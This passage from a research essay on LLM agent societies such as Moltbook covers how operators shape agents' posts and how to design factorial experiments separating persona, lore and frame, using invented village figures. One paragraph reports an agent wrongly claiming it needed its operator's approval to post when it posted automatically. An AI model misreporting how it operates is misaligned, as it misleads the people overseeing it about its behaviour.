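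The study doesn't show what happens when operators leave their agents alone, because hardly any did. Operators with more varied agents intervened about as often as those with repetitive ones, but they changed different things. Among operators with more varied agents, 39 per cent had most recently changed the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6 per cent of the others, who more often adjusted the agent's memory or stored context. The groups were small, and operators who feed their agents new sources may also choose different models.

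The interviews can't show how often people dictated posts, either. Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post, and operators who secretly wrote their agents' posts have little reason to volunteer for a study. All 11 interviewees were men, and most worked in technology.

### Operators as members of the society

Moltbook is worth studying as a society of agents and their human operators. Every agent there has an operator, but that doesn't make the site a fraud. In human societies, editors, speechwriters and parents also shape what others say. Operators may even keep Moltbook interesting. Lai and colleagues found that when the share of novel agents in a community was one percentage point higher, the other agents' posts were about 0.3 per cent more varied. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but clearly different from zero in only two.

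Many claims about the viral posts hold even if people prompted them. Agent accounts spread a lobster religion, and some agents adopted its language. People, models and shared files together produced a mythology within days. A command that overwrites an agent's identity is a security risk whether a person or a model wrote it.

To claim that agents spontaneously founded a church, wanted privacy or turned against humanity, an observer has to know that nobody suggested it. No outside observer knows this about the viral posts. Li concluded that the posts were "likely human performances staged through AI intermediaries", also without knowing whether anyone had suggested them. Cha and Kim handled the problem better in their study of identity claims. They had not checked that every account was non-human, so they limited their findings to text that looked as if an agent had written it.

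### What a reader would need to see

The minimum evidence for a viral post is a link to the live post, because some famous screenshots showed posts that never existed. Each degree of human involvement leaves traces in different records.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Identity and memory files, with dated changes | Beliefs and missions that the operator wrote in advance |
| The full prompt, with the operator's earlier messages | Suggested topics and dictated text |
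| The event that started the run | Whether a timer, another agent or the operator set it off |
| The model's output next to the published post | Edits, and posts that no model produced |
| Everything the agent posted that week, including deletions | How unusual the publicised post was |

Operators could alter logs on their own computers, so the best evidence would combine several sources. The company that runs the model could confirm that it produced the text, and Moltbook could confirm which account posted it and when. The evidence would also need to include the prompt, because a person could have written the text and told the model to repeat it. Prompts often contain private details, but an independent reviewer could read them and publish only the relevant parts.

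An agent's own account of its operator's involvement can be unreliable. One agent in Lai and colleagues' study said that it could not reply on Moltbook without its operator's approval, and that this requirement made its agency possible. Its operator told the researchers that no such approval step existed. The agent had been posting automatically every three hours.

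## Experimental designs that separate persona, lore and frame

The designers of a simulated village can rerun it with any sentence changed, whereas nobody can rerun Moltbook's first week with SOUL.md removed. Designers usually start with all their texts in place, remove one, and compare the results. This comparison misleads when two texts depend on each other, or when one can produce the same effect as the other.

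### When removing one text misleads

Suppose the villagers of Harrow End have a religion. The designers gave some of them priest personas and wrote lore in which a saint founded the village. The table shows the share of agents who profess the religion in three versions of the village. All the figures are invented.

| Type of village | Neither text | Priests only | Lore only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
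| Additive | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Synergistic | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Redundant | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the synergistic village, removing the lore lowers the outcome by 0.48 and removing the priests lowers it by 0.50. These losses add up to 0.98, but removing both texts lowers the outcome by only 0.58. The extra 0.40 is the interaction (0.60 − 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.02), the part of the effect that needs both texts. Removing either text eliminates it, so adding the two losses counts it twice.

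In the redundant village, the lore and the priests together raise the share from 0.02 to 0.60. Removing only the lore lowers it by 0.05, and removing only the priests lowers it by 0.10, so a researcher who tried each removal in turn would wrongly conclude that neither matters much. The interaction is −0.43 because either text alone produces most of the increase.

One way to divide the credit is to average each text's effect over both orders of adding them. In the synergistic village, the priests add 0.10 if they come first and 0.50 if they come after the lore, an average of 0.30. The lore adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.48 if it comes after the priests, an average of 0.28. The two averages sum to 0.58, the combined effect of both texts. These averages are Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. *MemoryForge* (2026) applies the same averaging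 to the variation in a persona score, and attributes 87.7 per cent to the model that plays the character and 12.3 per cent to the model that wrote the character's memories.

But the averages don't show how the texts interact. The priests' credit is 0.30 in the additive village and 0.315 in the redundant one, almost the same as in the synergistic village. Researchers therefore also need to publish the result for every combination of texts.

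Real cases are rarely this clear. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed the personality, human flaws and behaviour settings from prompts for simulated users of an AI assistant, first separately and then together. Removing any one of them significantly changed at most one of six measures, while removing all three changed five. They call the components synergistic but also say that each compensates for the others, which is redundancy in the terms used here.

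Their effect sizes support neither description consistently. For message length, the three single removals had effects of 0.12, 0.23 and 0.07 standard deviations, which sum to 0.42, and removing everything had an effect of 0.43. These effects simply add up, and each is too small to detect among 40 personas. For the number of turns, the texts do look redundant, since the single effects sum to 0.08 and the joint effect is 0.40. The sums are rough because each effect has its own standard deviation, but they show why a non-significant effect from removing a text is poor evidence that the text does nothing.

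### Eight versions of one village

Separating persona, lore and frame takes eight versions of the village, one for each combination in a 2×2×2 factorial design. The versions differ in whether there are priests (persona), whether there is a founding saint (lore), and whether the prompt calls the villagers humans or AIs (frame). The shares are again invented.

| Frame | Neither | Priests only | Saint only | Both |
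|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| AIs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

A factor's main effect is the average of the four cells that have it minus the average of the four that don't. For the priests this is 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20, for the saint 0.26 − 0.08 = 0.18, and for the AI frame 0.13 − 0.21 = −0.08. The most interesting result, which the main effects don't show, is that the priests and the saint reinforce each other only under the human frame. Their interaction is 0.40 under that frame and zero under the AI frame. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two values.

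Suppose the researcher can do 40 runs, five per cell, and that results from runs with identical text have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error, the typical size of chance error, depends on how many runs each comparison uses.

| Estimate | Groups compared | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 2 groups of 20 runs | 0.2 × √(2/20) = 0.063 |
| Two-way interaction, as a difference of differences | 4 groups of 10 runs | 0.2 × √(4/10) = 0.126 |
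| Three-way interaction | 8 groups of 5 runs | 0.2 × √(8/5) = 0.253 |
| One removal at a time | 2 groups of 10 runs | 0.2 × √(2/10) = 0.089 |

The last row divides the same 40 runs among four conditions: the full village and three villages with one text removed. This design can't estimate interactions, and its estimates are less precise than the factorial design's because the factorial design uses every run to estimate every main effect. Removing one text at a time would take 80 runs to match that precision.

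Forty runs would be enough to detect the main effects of the priests and the saint, each about three standard errors from zero. The three-way interaction of 0.40 is 1.6 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance. Halving its standard error would take 160 runs.

The unit of analysis throughout is the run. With 100 agents per village, 40 runs contain 4,000 agents. Because the agents in a village influence each other, treating all 4,000 as independent would wrongly shrink the standard error of a main effect to less than 0.02.

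Fractional designs run only some of the cells. Half of the 2×2×2 design could consist of priests alone, the saint alone, the AI frame alone, and all three together. With the shares above, the estimated effect of the priests would be (0.12 + 0.22)/2 − (0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, half its true value. The AI frame would appear to raise belief by 0.02, although it actually lowers it by 0.08. The half design confounds each main effect with the interaction of the other two factors, so repeating these four cells cannot correct the error.

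Using only four cells would not save runs either, because 40 runs give the same standard error of 0.063 whether they are spread over four cells or all eight. Fewer cells save money in a factory, where each new setting may mean rebuilding a machine, but writing another version of a prompt for a simulation takes little work. Fractional designs become useful with more factors. With five, 16 of the 32 cells are enough to separate all main effects and two-way interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

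Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, including planning, memory and reflection, on question-answering tasks. A formula with only main effects explained 92 per cent of the variation between combinations on one task, and adding two-way interactions made its predictions for held-out combinations worse. Interactions may matter less than the invented villages suggest, though Liu tested single agents, and a society has more ways to amplify a small difference.

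### What researchers have crossed so far

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) is the closest published experiment to the religion example. Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each makes one choice about the environment. The researchers crossed two factors, whether agents had a persona and whether they saw the payoffs. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, polluting and its counterparts formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in those scenarios, with 60 runs per cell.

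| | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | About 0% | About 0% |
| No persona | About 0% | 90% |

A researcher who started with personas and hidden payoffs and changed one at a time would have missed the effect, which appears only when both change, as in the synergistic village.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress attention to incentives, but the other 41 scenarios make this less certain. The equilibrium in those scenarios was for everyone to protect the environment, so agents that simply followed the payoffs should have reached it there too. Instead, removing the persona and showing the payoffs cut the same model's rate of reaching it from about 96 to 17 per cent. Agents without a persona were told only to act strategically, and that phrase may have pushed them towards selfish-looking choices regardless of the payoffs. They may also have misread a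 table with 16 outcomes.

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, come closer to crossing persona with lore. They built three investigation games with the same stages and kinds of action but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. They combined these with ten personas and three models in 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did in how often agents read documents, talked to characters and ran tests.

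The personas were all styles of learning, and more varied ones, such as a priest and a thief, might have narrowed that gap. Within a single story, the personas had large effects, with some always succeeding and others always failing. But a program trained to recognise the personas in one story identified them in another only 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Persona and story interacted, so the same persona changed behaviour differently in each story. Each story gave the agent a different role, as student, engineer or detective, so the experiment can't separate the effects of lore and frame.

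| Study | What it crosses | What stays fixed | Do agents affect each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoranjan and Gaikwad | Persona × visible payoffs, on four models | Role labels, one round of play | No |
| Wang, Lester and Srivastava | Story × persona × model | Stages, kinds of action | No, one agent at a time |
| Peng and colleagues | Length of the feed × text about what users usually do | Profiles, network, one model | Yes |
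| Roytburg and Ippolito | Persona × model | Platform text, scaffold | Yes |

Peng and colleagues combined each feed length (7, 10, 18 and 33 posts) with each of their three versions of the text about typical behaviour on Weibo. Roytburg and Ippolito ran 12 of the 24 possible ways to assign the four models in their networks to groups of personas.

Other studies vary several texts but don't test every combination. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) changes only one factor per condition, such as giving agents a self-interested persona or framing the choices in moral terms, so it can't show whether a selfish persona matters more under a moral frame. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026) tests agent debates with different combinations of three components: persona and task text, memory, and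 outside knowledge. Persona text with outside knowledge gave the most balanced debates, while using all three components brought only moderate gains.

None of these experiments crosses persona, lore and frame in a society whose agents talk to each other.

### What to put in place of the removed text

The instruction to act strategically shows that what replaces a persona matters as much as removing it. Deleting Agnes's biography leaves the model with its Assistant character or its idea of an average villager, so the experiment compares Agnes with that default. If the two behave alike, the biography may still strongly influence behaviour, because the default may already be as patient and neighbourly as Agnes. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's environmental scenarios, Llama-8B reached the green equilibrium almost as often without a persona as with one, which could mean either that the persona was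 ineffective or that the default already favours the environment.

| Replacement | Example from Harrow End | What it helps rule out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | The saint's life becomes a description of the road | That any text of this length has the effect | Agents start to talk about the road |
| Shuffled biographies | Agnes gets the carter's life story, and he gets hers | That the village only needs this set of biographies, whoever has them | Biographies contradict names, homes or family ties |
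| Invented occupations | The priest becomes a "tarrower" with the same listed duties | That the stereotype attached to the job title has the effect | The duties reveal the job |
| Paraphrases | The saint's life in other words | That one particular wording has the effect | The new wording changes the meaning |

Shuffling keeps the priests' religion in the village, so it can test the effect of who carries the doctrine but not the effect of the doctrine itself. Researchers also need to replace priests with ordinary villagers, because deleting them shrinks the village. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that, in teams of agents working on tasks, removing agents identified different ones as important than replacing their models did.

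Paraphrasing a persona can change agents' behavior more than researchers expect. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added one sentence at a time to the personas of four agents playing a public goods game, testing 26 wordings of each of five sentences. A sentence about disliking to end up with less than others made contributions more frequent in about half of its wordings and less frequent in the other half. The effect of a sentence about matching other people's contributions fell from 12 percentage points to 4 when the researchers moved it from the end of the persona to near the beginning. An instruction to take whatever earns the most credits cut contributions by 79 points, and this effect hardly depended on wording or position.

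Replacement text therefore has to go in the same place as the original, and one paraphrase is not enough. The spread among paraphrases also gives a baseline for judging other differences. If rewording the saint's life changes the share of believers by 0.15, a difference of 0.10 between the saint's life and a description of the road is weak evidence that the content matters.

Wang, Lester and Srivastava tested two replacements. When they rewrote a persona who learns through "conversation and discussion" as one who values "dialogic sense-making", the persona no longer behaved in a recognisably similar way across stories. They attribute this to the loss of concrete action words, but the new wording is also much more obscure. In a small test with 21 sessions, they replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. Agents investigating the disease then chose to talk in 52 per cent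 of their actions, up from 31 per cent. Removing one familiar cue apparently made the model rely more on the story, and giving a villager an invented occupation could have the same effect.

No single replacement for a persona is neutral, so it is better to use several. If priests change the village in the same direction whether they are compared with bakers, tarrowers or villagers with no biography, the result doesn't depend on the model's default character.

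The comparison village also has to leave room for change. When Liu, Shang and colleagues told agents to maximise their earnings, contributions fell almost to zero, so no sentence could have lowered them much further. The researchers chose a more neutral instruction before testing the sentences. Harrow End has the same problem if only 2 per cent of its villagers are religious when there are no priests, because a text that discourages religion would appear to have no effect.

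### A better priest experiment

Project Sid's single run can't show how much of Pastafarianism's spread came from the number of priests, their instruction to preach, or what GPT-4o already knew about the religion. An experiment could vary all three in a village of 100 agents, with zero, one, five or twenty planted villagers. Each planted villager's biography would be ordinary except for one of several alternative lines.

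| Doctrine | With missionary zeal | Without zeal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | You are a Pastafarian, and you try to convert everyone you meet. | You are a Pastafarian. |
| Invented | You follow Orrin, and you try to convert everyone you meet. | You follow Orrin. |
| None | You try to win everyone you meet over to whatever you care about. | An ordinary line about breakfast |

The bottom right cell is an ordinary villager, so it serves as the village with no priests. Testing each of the other five cells with three different numbers of priests gives 15 conditions, and the village without priests brings the total to 16. Running each condition ten times would take 160 runs.

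Believers in Orrin have to burn a lamp outside at noon, although oil is expensive. Only the planted believers' prompts contain this rule. GPT-4o should not associate Orrin with lamps unprompted, so a villager who lights one at noon has almost certainly learned the rule from somebody. The two doctrines' descriptions need to be similar in length, and their rules need to be equally costly to follow. Several invented doctrines would be better than one, in case Orrin is unusually appealing.

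Comparing the columns shows how much the instruction to preach adds. If quiet believers in Orrin gain nearly as many followers as missionaries, the agents' ordinary talk is enough to spread the religion. If only the missionaries succeed, the designers wrote the spread into the prompt. The condition that assigns zeal but no doctrine leaves the agents the most freedom. If they start a religion, its content will come from the model or the group, but they may well campaign for something secular instead, such as better bread.

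Varying the number of priests helps show whether priests or villagers spread the doctrine. If one priest leads to almost as many converts as twenty, the villagers must be passing the doctrine on, and the conversation logs should include conversions with no priest present. If converts increase in proportion to the number of priests, and villagers convert only after meeting one, the priests are converting them directly.

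To keep the comparison fair, the same 80 villagers would have ordinary biographies in every condition, and only they would count as possible converts. Otherwise, twenty priests would raise the share of believers by 0.20 without converting anyone.

### Measuring belief

Altera's keyword count couldn't tell a believer from a villager who mocked the Spaghetti Monster. A better measure would combine several signs.

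- **Stated belief.** At fixed times, researchers copy each villager and ask the copy what it believes, so the question never enters the village. *Ask WhAI* (2025) asks its agents about a belief after every encounter and sorts the answers into sceptical, neutral and believing, which also allows an agent to lose its faith.
- **Knowledge.** The copy explains what the religion requires without any hints.
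- **Costly action.** The villager burns oil at noon with no priest nearby.
- **A false religion.** The copy also answers a question about a faith that nobody in the village has preached. If 15 per cent claim to follow it, a similar share of the professed belief in Orrin may be mere agreeableness.

The researchers should ask the same questions before any agent has spoken. Liu, Shang and colleagues made a similar check in a game designed to show cooperation spreading from group to group. Three sentences changed contributions as predicted, but all three effects were already present in the first round, before any agent had seen what others gave. In Harrow End, belief present at the start comes from the prompt, so it can't be evidence of conversion.

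An average share of believers can also hide differences between runs. A mean of 0.30 could come from ten villages with 30 per cent believers each, or from five villages where the religion died out and five where it reached 60 per cent. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also reports the share of runs in which more than half of the agents believe at the end. Its populations have 30 agents, and in most experiments about 12 or 15 per cent of them are believers at the start. It repeats each condition between 15 and 100 times. Ten runs would be too few for this measure, since the estimate would have a standard error of 0.16 if the true rate were one half.

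### Cost and the choice of model

If 30 per cent of the 100 villagers act at each of 100 steps, as in Roytburg and Ippolito's networks, one run takes 3,000 turns and 160 runs take 480,000. Assuming 5,000 tokens per turn and $1 per million tokens, the 160 runs would cost $2,400, comparable to the thousands of dollars that Smallville's single run cost in 2023. Simulating longer lives costs much more. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 graphics processors, among the more expensive chips for running language models, for about 700 hours in total to simulate ten worlds of 50 agents.

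Small samples can identify the strongest effect, but the others need larger ones. Liu, Shang and colleagues ran a baseline and each of the five sentences in 268 configurations, each with its own model and wording, for 1,608 runs. They drew smaller samples from these to see how often the conclusions matched those from the full set. Four configurations were almost always enough to pick out the strongest sentence. With 40 configurations, all five conclusions matched 80 per cent of the time.

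Running every simulation on one model can give a precise answer that holds only for that model. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's study, the striking interaction appeared in two Qwen models but not in Llama or Mistral. In Liu's study of scaffolds, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama by an average of 0.040 over ten repetitions. It raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama by 0.072, though Liu ran that comparison only once. Alisch and colleagues found that the tone of first contact predicted lasting pairs with two other persona collections, but not in ten worlds run on Llama 4 Scout.

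Even a set of five models can be too small to show whether persona or model has the larger effect. In Roytburg and Ippolito's two-model networks, model explained slightly more of the variation in comments per post than persona did. Without the runs that included GLM-4, persona explained 13.3 per cent of the variation and model only 2.3 per cent.

Researchers can treat the model as a fourth factor and divide the runs among several models. More runs per model won't remove the uncertainty about untested models. If the true effect of priests varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over four models has a standard error of at least 0.1, even with a thousand runs on each. Once a single model's estimate is reasonably precise, the next 40 runs are more useful on a different model.
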